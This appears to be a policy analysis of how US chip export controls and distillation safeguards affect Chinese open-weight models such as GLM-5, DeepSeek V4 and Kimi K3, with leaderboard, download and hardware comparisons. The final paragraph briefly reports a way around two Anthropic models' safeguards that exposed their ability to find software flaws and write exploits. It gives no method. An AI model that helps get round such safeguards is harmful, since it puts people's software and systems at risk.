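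Training GLM-5 on Ascends would have been possible. If the chips had reached the same share of their 16-bit speed as DeepSeek's H800s did, the main run would have needed about 3,300 Ascend 910Cs for 90 days, and Huawei has made hundreds of thousands of them. The harder problem is keeping thousands of chips working together on less mature software, which DeepSeek failed to do with R2.

The evidence for inference is better, though it comes from Zhipu. Zhipu's engineers stored most of GLM-5's weights in four bits each to fit the model on a single Huawei server. They report that one Chinese machine performs about as well as "dual-GPU international clusters" and halves the cost of handling long texts. The comparison is hard to interpret because two H100s have only 160 gigabytes of memory in total, and the weights would fill about 370 gigabytes at four bits each, so Zhipu must have meant larger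 machines.

GLM-5 supports the view that Chinese chips can serve a strong open-weight model. It is only weak evidence that Zhipu could have trained the model without American chips, because Zhipu may have rented Nvidia chips abroad or used older stock.

### DeepSeek V4's disputed hardware

DeepSeek V4 appeared on April 23, 2026, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Accounts of its training chips contradict each other.

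| Account | Training chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Nvidia Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia | An unnamed US official |
| Tom's Hardware | Huawei Ascends | Reported alongside Huawei's support for running V4 |
| ChinaTalk | Nvidia chips, apparently the older Hopper generation | A Chinese blogger's reading of the technical report, and its own analysis |

Two months before the release, a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are illegal to export to China without a licence, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official declined to say how the government knew. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the American chips and, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers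 including Nvidia sources say*, to say publicly that it had used Huawei's. The accusation is therefore hard to test, because a lack of traces and a denial would both be consistent with it.

Tom's Hardware took the opposite view, writing that DeepSeek had avoided Nvidia's supply chain by training V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. It also reported that Huawei's systems could run the model from the day of its release, but this does not show that DeepSeek trained it on them.

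ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) concludes that DeepSeek still trained on Nvidia chips but designed V4 to run on Chinese ones. The technical report is consistent with this: DeepSeek tested a key piece of its software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, published the version for Nvidia's CUDA, and checked other new code against CUDA programs. DeepSeek therefore most likely trained V4 on Nvidia chips, but this evidence does not show which generation it used or where the chips were.

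V4's size also doesn't settle which chips DeepSeek used to train it. At the speed DeepSeek reached with V3, its old cluster of 2,048 H800s could have finished V4 Pro's main training run in about 160 days. Roughly 2,700 Ascend 910Cs or 900 B200s could have finished it in the same time. Analysts think far more of each chip reached China, so DeepSeek could have used any of them.

The chip shortage is easier to see in how slowly DeepSeek's compute grew. V4 Pro's main run took about three times as many operations as V3's had 16 months earlier. If the largest runs grew fourfold a year, they grew more than sixfold in that time. DeepSeek's compute would then have halved relative to the largest runs, which would add two to three months to the lag under the formula.

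DeepSeek estimates that V4 trails the leading closed models by about three to six months. It bases this on reasoning tests, where V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was five months old by then, which is consistent with the estimate. But DeepSeek chose the tests, and CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months using its own selection. ChinaTalk also thinks V4 feels further behind than DeepSeek admits.

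V4 was also slow to arrive. DeepSeek released V3 less than eight months after V2 but took twice as long to release V4, although smaller updates came out in between. Sources told the Chinese outlet 36Kr, in an account translated by ChinaTalk, that DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025, while it was adapting to new chips and its staff disagreed over the direction of training. They also said that shortages of compute and cash led DeepSeek to postpone a model that could generate images.

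Without the chip controls, DeepSeek would have had less reason to move to Huawei, and V4 would probably have come out months earlier. But the controls did not force the move. Moonshot and other Chinese labs kept using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, while DeepSeek, according to ChinaTalk, faced more pressure to prove that Chinese chips could work. That pressure and DeepSeek's own decisions also contributed to the delay.

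The evidence on inference is more direct because it comes from the developer. When DeepSeek announced V4, it said a shortage of high-end compute limited how many requests V4 Pro could handle, and it expected to cut prices once Huawei shipped more Ascend 950 systems later in the year. Parts of the model's design also reduce the compute needed for inference. For very long texts, DeepSeek reports that V4 Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that V3.2 did, and a tenth of the memory for keeping track of earlier text. Because DeepSeek published the weights, other companies that run the model get these savings too.

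### Kimi K3 and rented chips

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and describes it as the first open model in the three-trillion-parameter class (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3*, 2026). Shen reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with American models within "weeks", and that some observers saw it as a sign that the chip controls had failed (*Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026).

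Moonshot claimed a 2.5-fold efficiency gain for K3. If this means that a given amount of training compute now goes 2.5 times as far, the gain is worth three to four months under the lag formula. The model's design offers some support for a saving. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), the released configuration file shows that 69 of the model's 93 layers use a form of attention that needs less compute. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the compute it needs grows steeply as texts get longer. The 69 layers keep a fixed-size summary instead. This mainly saves compute on long texts, so it can't confirm the overall figure.

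*GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in K3's development. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes allegations that Moonshot gained access to export-controlled Nvidia hardware. These accounts may concern the same chips. Renting such chips abroad was generally legal until November 2026, so an allegation of access does not by itself show smuggling.

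A rough calculation shows why renting mattered. K3 has 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for V4, the main run would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, twice V4 Pro's total. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, Moonshot would need about 7,000 H100e for 90 days. One data centre can now rent Chinese companies only 758 H100s without a licence, about a ninth of that number, and the same run on those chips would take more than two years.

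If the reports are right, K3 is evidence that access to chips still matters, because Moonshot used chips that the controls were meant to deny it. With only the chips available in China, Moonshot would probably have released a smaller model or taken longer. Distillation complicates the comparison. Anthropic's count of Moonshot's exchanges with Claude covers May to July 2026, which was probably too late to affect K3's main training run but possibly in time for its final training.

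### The delays reported in November 2026

The most direct evidence on the new remote-access rule comes from a November 26 Reuters report, republished by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. Two of them said Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. According to the report, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

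The report's sources attribute different delays to each cause, though some accounts of the report treat the causes as one. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) also separates the causes.

| Reported delay | Cause given | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 missed its November date | Distillation safeguards, in part | Has happened |
| Moonshot's work has slowed | Distillation safeguards | Has happened, according to one person |
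| GLM-5.5 slips into early 2027 or later | The chip rule | Forecast by one person |
| Moonshot's release interval at least doubles | The chip rule | Forecast, if it loses all overseas compute |

The timing supports this division. Existing rentals were safe until February, so the rule is unlikely to have caused Zhipu to miss a November release unless data centres began cutting off Chinese customers early. The safeguards came first, and Moonshot has reportedly responded by distilling Google's and Meta's models, because OpenAI and Anthropic have made theirs harder to copy. That may weaken the effect of the safeguards until Google and Meta tighten theirs too.

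The chip rule should hurt Moonshot more than Zhipu, because Moonshot trains on rented chips abroad. Constantin reports that Moonshot is looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The rule would still apply in Europe unless each site stayed below the threshold. Zhipu has partly opened a data centre that runs on Chinese chips. If it still expects the rule to delay GLM-5.5, it probably needs foreign compute to train its largest model.

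The forecast of "a year or more" for Moonshot would also imply that at least half of its training compute is abroad, if a shortage of training chips alone determines how often it releases a model and its models stay the same size. Under those assumptions, doubling the interval between releases means losing half of its training compute.

A longer interval between releases also increases the capability lag, since a developer falls further behind each day until its next release. This adds an average of three months to the lag if releases come every six months, and six months if they come once a year. The forecast therefore implies an average lag about three months longer, close to what the formula gives for halving a developer's compute. Just before a new release, the lag would be six months longer.

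These accounts warrant caution. Employees may find it easier to blame Washington or Anthropic than a technical problem, and Zhipu has shareholders who want an explanation for a missed date. Zhipu and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. Moonshot's forecast assumes a total loss of overseas compute, but the rule allows small rentals and case-by-case licences.

Later coverage adds little. Easy Mandarin News' *The U.S. Tightens Restrictions on Computing Power* (2026), published on December 2, repeats the possible delays and the February deadline. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also blames both the US government and American AI companies for the pressure on Chinese labs. Several of the articles repeat the same Reuters interviews, so there is less evidence than their number suggests. A Business Times headline provides more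 independent evidence, reporting that Asian data centres are approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. If so, some operators expect to lose Chinese business, whatever the labs say about their models.

Kimi K4's release date will be an early test of the forecast about the chip rule. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so a successor would normally appear around January 2027, before the deadline for existing rentals. If Moonshot misses January, the safeguards or ordinary technical trouble would be more likely causes than the loss of those rentals. If K4 still hasn't appeared by the summer, that would fit the forecast much better.

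Counting releases would be a poor test of how chip export changes affect Chinese models, because developers short of compute can keep publishing improved versions of older models while their largest projects wait. The number of releases could hold steady as the best Chinese models fall further behind. Zhipu's GLM-5.4, released on November 23, is built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and Zhipu says it can match models with two to three trillion.

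The table sets each case against the rules in force when the developer was working on the model.

| Rule | Release | Training hardware | What the case supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 controls, with the H800 still on sale | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | H800s, according to DeepSeek | Controls that allow a close substitute remove little compute |
| October 2023 controls, with the H20 still on sale | Hunyuan-Large | H20s, according to Tencent | A rich company can buy more slow chips, at a higher cost |
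| April 2025 H20 ban | Qwen3, MiniMax-M1, Ernie 4.5, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 | H800s for part of M1's training; mostly unclear for the rest | No visible pause in releases, and little sign that the ban caused openness |
| Controls on chips sent to China, with rental abroad allowed | GLM-5 | Unclear; Chinese chips for inference | Chinese chips can run a strong model |
| Same | DeepSeek V4 | Disputed, probably Nvidia | Slow growth in compute and a long delay, with several causes |
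| Same | Kimi K3 | Reportedly Nvidia chips abroad | Access to advanced chips still matters, and rental provided it |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4, both unreleased | Rented chips abroad for Moonshot; unclear for Zhipu | Anonymous forecasts of delay; safeguards are the better explanation so far |

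## Open-weight releases from countries with more, or fewer, chips

The releases in the previous section all came from developers under the same American export controls. American companies can buy as many advanced chips as they can pay for. If chip access determined who supplies open-weight models, the United States should lead, followed by the countries that import the most American chips.

### Counting models on the leaderboard

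Meinhardt and colleagues took their December 2025 ranking of the top 25 open-weight models from a version of Arena's user-voted leaderboard (Arena, 2026). The table shows a repeat of their count for late 2026, using the licence Arena lists for each model.

| | December 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models in the top 25 | 23 | 22 |
| American models in the top 25 | 1 | 3 |
| French models in the top 25 | 1 | 0 |
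| Best Chinese score | 1,442 | 1,487 |
| Best American score | 1,368 | 1,452 |
| Chinese models above the best American one | 22 | 15 |

China's share has hardly changed, but the lead of its best open model over the best American one has fallen from 74 points to 35. A model with a 74-point lead wins about 60% of votes against its rival, and one with a 35-point lead wins about 55%.

The count depends on how Arena labels models. It includes Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has its own licence. Without that model, the split would be 21 Chinese and four American models. Arena also labels every Alibaba model scoring above 1,441 as proprietary, but Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August, so the count may be missing a strong Chinese model.

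Arena's open-licence entries lack an American model that matters more, Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published on October 15. In August Meta had promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, whose closed version scores 1,493, slightly above Kimi K3's 1,487. If the open version does equally well, an American model is the best open model in the world, or at least tied for best.

Chinese models do better on other tests. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, compared developers' published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on a command line. Neither Muse Spark Open nor Beam, a new model from the American start-up Reflection AI, matched the top Chinese models.

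### Where American compute went

Comparing each company's best closed model with its best open one shows how much it holds back.

| Developer | Best closed score | Best open-licence score | Closed model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,485 | 1,352 | 133 |
| Meta (without Muse Spark Open) | 1,511 | 1,425 | 86 |
| Google | 1,526 | 1,452 | 74 |
| Alibaba | 1,484 | 1,441 | 43 |
| Mistral | 1,408 | 1,426 | −18 |
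| Xiaomi | 1,448 | 1,480 | −32 |

Google alone owns more compute than all Chinese developers together can use, by the estimates above. Its best open model, Gemma 4 31B, has only 31 billion parameters and would fit on one H100. Google could presumably release a much stronger one, since it sells much stronger models.

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called open models a strategic asset, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b the next month. Despite the policy and the company's chips, that model is still OpenAI's best open-licence model on the leaderboard.

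Prices suggest that a company with enough chips to serve its own customers has a lot to lose by publishing its best model. On Arena's list, an Anthropic model that scores 1,504 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Zhipu's best open model scores 1,482 and costs $1.40 and $4.40. If 95% of tokens are input, Anthropic collects $12.00 per million tokens and Zhipu collects $1.55. Part of the difference reflects performance on harder tasks, which chat votes don't capture, and Anthropic's model may cost more to run. But outside hosts also compete to sell an open model, which pushes its price down.

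Nvidia has different incentives because it earns money when people run any model on its chips. Its largest open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has 550 billion parameters and scores 1,426, 61 points below Kimi K3. Nvidia has easier access to its chips than any customer does, but it can't sell the ones it keeps for training.

### Meta's two reversals

Meta is the most useful American case because it changed its policy twice while it could buy whatever chips it wanted. It had published the weights of its Llama models for years, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model after nine months of development. Quartz (2026) reported that the company hoped to open later versions.

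Meta did so within months. On August 10 it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its larger Muse model (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). In September it released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Muse Spark Open followed in October with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Its licence has "limited commercial terms" (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026), so the model probably belongs in the G7's lowest grade of openness. Meta's strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Spark 1.3, remain closed.

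Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* argues that Meta first closed its models to chase OpenAI and Anthropic, then changed course as the cost of running AI surged and businesses wanted more control over their models. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) adds that Mark Zuckerberg published a long essay with the August release, partly to set Meta apart from companies that had lobbied Washington for help against distillation. Both are outside readings of Meta's motives, and both concern its position against competitors. A lack of chips can't explain why Meta closed its models or why it opened them again.

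### New American developers and federal support

Reflection AI, founded in 2024 by former Google DeepMind researchers, plans to make open weights its main business. It sells support and private installations to large companies and governments, especially those that can't or won't use Chinese models, according to Huxiu's *美国版 DeepSeek 交卷了* (2026). It has raised over $4 billion, including about $800 million from Nvidia. In June it signed a $6.3 billion deal to use Nvidia chips in a SpaceX data centre (Forlini, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, 2026).

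Reflection has disclosed enough about Beam to estimate the compute behind it. The model activates about 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters at a time and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 23 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Reflection's first training stage used as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's main run. Reflection then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with 10,500 GB300s. Each GB300 equals about 2.5 H100s, so together they equal about 26,000 H100s, 35 times what one data centre can now rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Even if the chips ran at only 5% of peak speed, this stage would have taken about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice as many as the first.

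Reflection says that Beam is competitive with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and behind Kimi K3, and that it used no distillation. Beam's weights appeared four months after GLM-5.2, which Epoch AI dates to June 16. This is a good result for a first model, but it also shows that plentiful chips don't immediately put a new developer ahead of experienced ones.

The US government is also becoming a customer. In May the Department of Energy chose Reflection to supply models to its national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). In August the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which is meant to produce open-weight models for science. The start-up Arcee AI will lead development of the first, Genesis-Science-1, while government scientists supply data and expertise. In the announcement, the department asks outsiders for models, training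 data and fine-tuning work, but does not say how much computing power the programme will have. For now, the initiative helps developers by showing that there is demand for American open models, which is different from supplying chips.

### France

Mistral, France's leading AI company, can import Nvidia chips without the licences that Chinese companies need. It said it had trained Mistral Large 3, an open model released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200s. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 newer Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 35,000 H100s, for a data centre near Paris.

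Mistral's open models help it sell to European businesses that don't want to hand their data to American companies, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Mistral has had more chips since 2025 but has fallen down the ranking. Mistral Large 3 was fourth among open models in the Stanford count. By late 2026, Mistral's best entry scored 1,426 and ranked 31st among models with an open licence. Most of the models that overtook it came from Chinese companies under stricter export controls, though some of those companies probably trained on more chips than Mistral did.

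### The United Arab Emirates

The timing of the UAE's open-weight releases doesn't support a simple link to US export decisions, although the UAE is where such a link should be easiest to find. Its developers publish their weights with state backing, and it has needed US licences for advanced chips since 2023.

The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, published Falcon 180B in September 2023. It trained the model on up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon's cloud, so it didn't have to import them. Training used 3.5 trillion tokens and, with all 180 billion parameters active, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. This is slightly more than DeepSeek used 15 months later for V3, yet V3 ranks 219th on Arena's November board and Falcon 180B Chat ranks 390th out of 427. Better methods and data mattered far more than the amount of compute.

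In September 2025 the Emirati company G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 Think, a reasoning model unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. They built it on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5, so a Chinese lab had already done the most expensive part of the training. Two months later, the US authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, equivalent to about 88,000 H100s. The university trained its next model, K2-V2, from scratch and released it in December 2025, too soon to have depended on those chips.

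Microsoft also had licences for its own data centres in the UAE. It said in November 2025 that it had shipped chips equal to 21,500 A100s and could send another 60,400, or about 26,000 H100e in total. Microsoft can rent these to any customer, so they aren't necessarily available for training Emirati models.

### South Korea and India

Both governments buy or subsidise chips for domestic AI developers. South Korea lends state-bought chips to teams competing to build a national model, and expects them to publish the results. The five teams it chose in August 2025 have since published large models, including one of 519 billion parameters from SK Telecom. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that South Korea would receive more than 260,000 of its chips, with at least 50,000 going to the government.

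Arena's rankings don't support Axios's description of the South Korean and Emirati models as top-tier. The highest-ranked Korean model, a closed one from Upstage, scores 1,387, below DeepSeek's R1 from January 2025. Arena's voters write mostly in languages other than Korean, so the rankings may undervalue models built for Korean users.

India offers start-ups subsidised access to a pool of about 38,000 chips. It allotted 4,096 H100s for six months to Sarvam AI, which published the weights of models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in early 2026. If Sarvam had used every chip continuously for those six months at the speed DeepSeek achieved, it could have performed 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice as many as in the main training run of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Arena names no Indian developer among its top 300 models. Sarvam designed its models for Indian languages, which account for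 a small share of Arena's votes, and it was training at this scale for the first time.

### Setting compute against the best open model

Putting these countries in one table looks like the obvious test of whether chips matter.

| Country | H100e | What the compute figure covers | Best open-licence model on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 million | Google alone | Gemma 4 31B, 1,452 |
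| China | 2.8 million | All developers, including overseas rental | Kimi K3, 1,487 |
| South Korea | 650,000 | Nvidia's announced deliveries | None named in the top 300 |
| UAE | 114,000 | Chips that Washington has licensed | Falcon 180B Chat, 390th place |
| India | 38,000 | State pool, counting each chip as one H100 | None named in the top 300 |
| France | 35,000 | Mistral's 2026 purchase | A Mistral model, 1,426 |

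The compute column mixes figures for single companies with figures for whole countries, and some include deliveries that may not have happened yet. South Korea's total, for example, includes large orders from Samsung and Hyundai, which need chips for factories and cars as well as language models. A fair comparison would count only the chips each developer has available for training.

Even with perfect figures, there would be too few cases to estimate an effect. Only China, the United States and France have an open model in Arena's top 150. Three countries can be ranked in six ways, so their rankings by compute and by capability would match by chance one time in six. The rankings currently differ because China's open models are ahead of those from the United States, but adding Muse Spark Open could reverse their order.

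The table is more useful for testing absolute claims, since one counterexample can disprove them. South Korea and India show that buying chips does not guarantee a leading open model. Abundant chips don't guarantee a release either, since Anthropic has an enormous computing budget but no open-licence model on the board. But no developer has reached the top of the open ranking without access to at least a couple of thousand modern chips, so compute still matters.

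Chips therefore limit how capable an open model can be, but whether a developer releases one depends largely on its business. An American licence to import more chips should add to the supply of open models only if the recipient wants to publish and knows how to train a strong model. G42's chips will help test this. The clearest sign that they made a difference would be an Emirati open model that performs much better than Falcon and isn't built on a Chinese model.

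## Where the released weights go and whose chips run them

People can use an open-weight model by downloading it or by paying a company that runs it. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, publishes download counts, but most companies don't disclose which models they run. Every figure for the spread of Chinese models therefore leaves out much of their use.

### Downloads

Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba's Qwen models passed 3 billion downloads in the six months to mid-August 2026. Hugging Face counted 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's so far that year. The periods differ slightly, and the Qwen total may include downloads from other sites, but this probably doesn't explain the sevenfold gap between Qwen and Google.

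Download counts don't show how many people use a model. Software often downloads a model again each time it starts on a new server, so a small model inside a popular program can be downloaded an enormous number of times. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in the site's history, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%. No model published in 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded. Downloads are therefore a poor guide to how widely Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 has spread.

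Shares by country are also hard to interpret. Hugging Face (2026) put Chinese models at 41% of downloads over the previous year, the largest share of any country. It also attributed about half of all downloads to models from individuals or groups with no clear home country. If both figures covered the same downloads, only about 9% would be left for American, European and all other models, so the 41% probably excludes models without a known country.

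### Derivatives and community fine-tunes

A derivative is a model made from an existing one, for example by fine-tuning or compressing it. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August 2026, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. The Qwen figure is 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta.

Other counts of Qwen derivatives are much higher. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, and Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* gives more than 200,000. Hugging Face reports 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, Hugging Face's count would take about two years to reach Alibaba's, so the two counts must cover different things. Alibaba also runs its own model-sharing site, ModelScope, which may explain part of the difference.

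Many derivatives are only format conversions. Hugging Face found 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers, and Alibaba had published only 54 of them. If the count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives includes these conversions, they make up almost a fifth of it. However, according to the August report, most American releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 started from Chinese models. Their developers could buy advanced chips freely, but they still saved compute by building on models that Chinese companies had already trained.

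Jin and colleagues found that the best community versions of a model, made by people other than its developer, often match or beat the developer's own release. They took 189 official releases and 1,792 community versions of American and Chinese models from a public leaderboard. For each country, they compared the best scores on six tests of skills such as mathematics, science and following instructions. The community versions' advantage was largest among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and shrank as models got larger.

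Some of this advantage is probably luck. For one Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the study had one official score and scores for 207 community versions. If each version had a 50% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, and their errors were independent, the best of the 207 would still score about 60%. Real fine-tunes share many of their parent's errors, so luck adds less than this, but some of their makers may also have trained on the leaderboard's public questions. The data end in March 2025, before most of the large Chinese models came out.

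Jin and colleagues suggest that large official releases already score close to the best anyone could get. Hardware may be another reason, since a hobbyist can fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card, but few outsiders have the machines to fine-tune one with hundreds of billions. If so, a chip shortage at a Chinese lab matters less for its small models, because other people can finish the work on their own chips.

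### OpenRouter's sample

OpenRouter passes developers' requests to hundreds of models and publishes how many tokens each one handles. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. In mid-July, Chinese companies held the top five places by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

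These figures overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. Developers use OpenRouter to compare models and switch between them, so its customers probably care more about price than most. Large companies with OpenAI or Anthropic contracts usually send their requests to them directly, and OpenRouter doesn't count that use. It also misses anyone who runs Qwen on their own servers, which on its own would understate the Chinese share.

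A share of tokens also differs from a share of spending. If Chinese models handled 61% of tokens at $1.55 per million and the rest cost $12.00 per million, the Chinese models would receive only 17% of spending. Those are the average prices calculated earlier for Zhipu's best open model and an Anthropic model. The low price is a large part of Chinese models' appeal. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

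### Chinese models inside American products

Both sources miss some of the most important use. The American coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Each programmer who uses Composer 2 relies on Moonshot's work, but Cursor needed to download the weights only once.

*中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (张颖, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that 80% of the American open-source AI start-ups that pitched to the investment firm a16z had built on Chinese models. This gives a rough idea of how common the practice is among start-ups working with open models, but it excludes the many that use only closed ones.

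Jin and colleagues found that American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek, even though researchers at American companies use the Chinese models in their papers. Jin and colleagues suspect that company lawyers prefer not to name a Chinese model. Publication delay may also contribute, because US patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing, and many that mention models from 2025 would still have been secret.

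### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Moonshot trained K3 to work with most of its weights stored in four bits each. At four bits, 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes. The published files are larger, at 1.56 terabytes (AMD, 2026), because they store some parts at higher precision. Holding them in memory takes 20 H100s, compared with 35 at one byte per parameter.

K3's mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic for each token but not the memory the model needs. The model divides most of its parameters into 896 groups, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. Different tokens use different experts, so all 896 have to stay in memory.

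| Setup | Who describes it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 8 AMD MI355X chips | AMD | The model loads and answers test questions correctly; AMD makes no claim about speed |
| 16 Nvidia H200s | A user's report on Hugging Face | The model runs on Nvidia's older chips |
| 64 or more chips with fast links | Moonshot | The company's recommendation for efficient service |

The user's report is titled *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*. Moonshot AI recommends the larger setup because the model runs more efficiently when more chips share fast connections. At the $30,000 per H100 assumed earlier, 64 chips would cost about $1.9 million, not including servers, networking or electricity.

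At 500 tokens a second per chip, the speed assumed earlier for Moonshot's own service, this machine would process about 2.8 billion tokens a day. That is enough for 550 people who each run a coding agent all day, or 140,000 people who each use 20,000 tokens in ordinary conversations. One such system could therefore serve the staff of a university or ministry, but it could not replace a national AI service.

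Export controls on data-centre chips hardly affect who can use small models. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up 3.5 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. Models of this size or smaller account for most downloads.

K3 can also run on chips that the United States does not control. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud unit said its system of Zhenwu M890 chips was compatible with K3, and that a platform using Huawei's Ascend 910C had also been adapted for the model. Neither announcement shows how fast or cheaply the chips run it.

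Moonshot AI's licence for K3 requires an agreement from hosts with large total revenue, so Amazon would need one even if it earned nothing from the model. A bank or hospital that runs K3 only for its own staff does not need one, however large it is.

### Countries with training chips, inference chips or neither

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of public cloud regions, which are groups of data centres whose computing power the owner rents out. They found such regions in only 39 countries. Thirty of those countries had regions with GPUs, the type of chip that most AI models run on. The United States and China together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the other 28 countries had 52 combined.

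| Group | Chips in its public clouds | What a published model offers |
|---|---|---|
| "Compute North" | Suitable for training | A starting point for the country's own models |
| "Compute South" | Suitable for running models | A strong model that the country can run and adapt but could not have trained |
| "Compute Desert" | None | Small models, or remote access to a copy in another country |

The last column, an inference from the hardware, suggests that the middle group gains most from open weights. In Brazil, for example, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model in June 2026 that it had built on Qwen. K3 gives a country in the third group little independence, because the country would still need a foreign data centre to run it.

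The count covers only public clouds, so it misses private and government clusters, and it treats a region with a few GPUs the same as one with thousands. More countries have also bought chips since 2024.

American rules can move a country between these groups. Indonesia is one of the five countries that the November 2026 rule added to the licence requirement for advanced chips. A hospital group in Jakarta could therefore download K3 freely but might need US permission to import the American chips to run it. It could also buy Huawei chips, if any were available.

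### American chips serving Chinese models

Outside China, Chinese models run mostly on American hardware. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick reported in November 2026 that American-owned data centres, including some in Latin America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, rent capacity to companies that offer Chinese models worldwide. American providers such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks sell access to Chinese models, and Nvidia publishes resources to help customers run them on its chips.

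Feldgoise and colleagues argue that US policy undermines itself. The United States wants other countries to use American chips and American models, but the more American chips it exports, the more places can run Chinese models. Chinese developers also benefit financially when hosts pay them, as K3's licence can require. The article is a commentary and doesn't estimate how much of the capacity in data centres with exported American chips goes to Chinese models. If the share is small, this effect matters much less.

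The November rule on remote access does little to change this pattern, because it does not cover a foreign host that serves a Chinese model to its own customers. Moonshot could also rent five 64-chip B200 systems in one foreign data centre to run K3 without passing the rule's threshold.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Until June 2026, American export controls had affected foreign users mainly through hardware. The licence requirement for foreign access that the Commerce Department imposed on June 12 then led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe what followed:

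1. On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos.
2. On July 1 Anthropic restored international access to Fable, the more widely used model, with tighter safeguards.

The reported trigger was a way around the models' safeguards that exposed their ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose the controls but accept that this worry was reasonable.

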